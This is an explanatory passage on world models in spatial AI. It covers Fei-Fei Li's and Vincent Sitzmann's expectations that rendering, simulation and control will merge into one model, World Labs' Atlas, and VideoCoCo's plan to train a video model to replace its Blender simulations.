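Li expects that one foundation model will eventually render, simulate or plan, depending on what its user needs. World Labs already calls Atlas an "omni world model", though Atlas outputs pictures and geometry, not robot actions. Sitzmann also expects vision and control to merge, but he would have the network learn its internal structure.

There is still no established recipe for building such a model, according to the notes to TWIML's *World Models and the Future of Spatial AI with Justin Johnson* (2026), which mention both explicit 3D and generative approaches. The systems with a separate program avoid the problem by dividing the work between several models.

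Training could bring the two approaches together. Fei-Fei Li said in an interview that she expects physics engines and world generators to merge. VideoCoCo describes a similar goal of training a video model to do what its Blender programs do, so that it no longer needs to run a simulation for each clip. This would make generation faster and might improve the physics. But if the model then made the ball land after 0.45 seconds, nobody could fix the error by editing a line of code.
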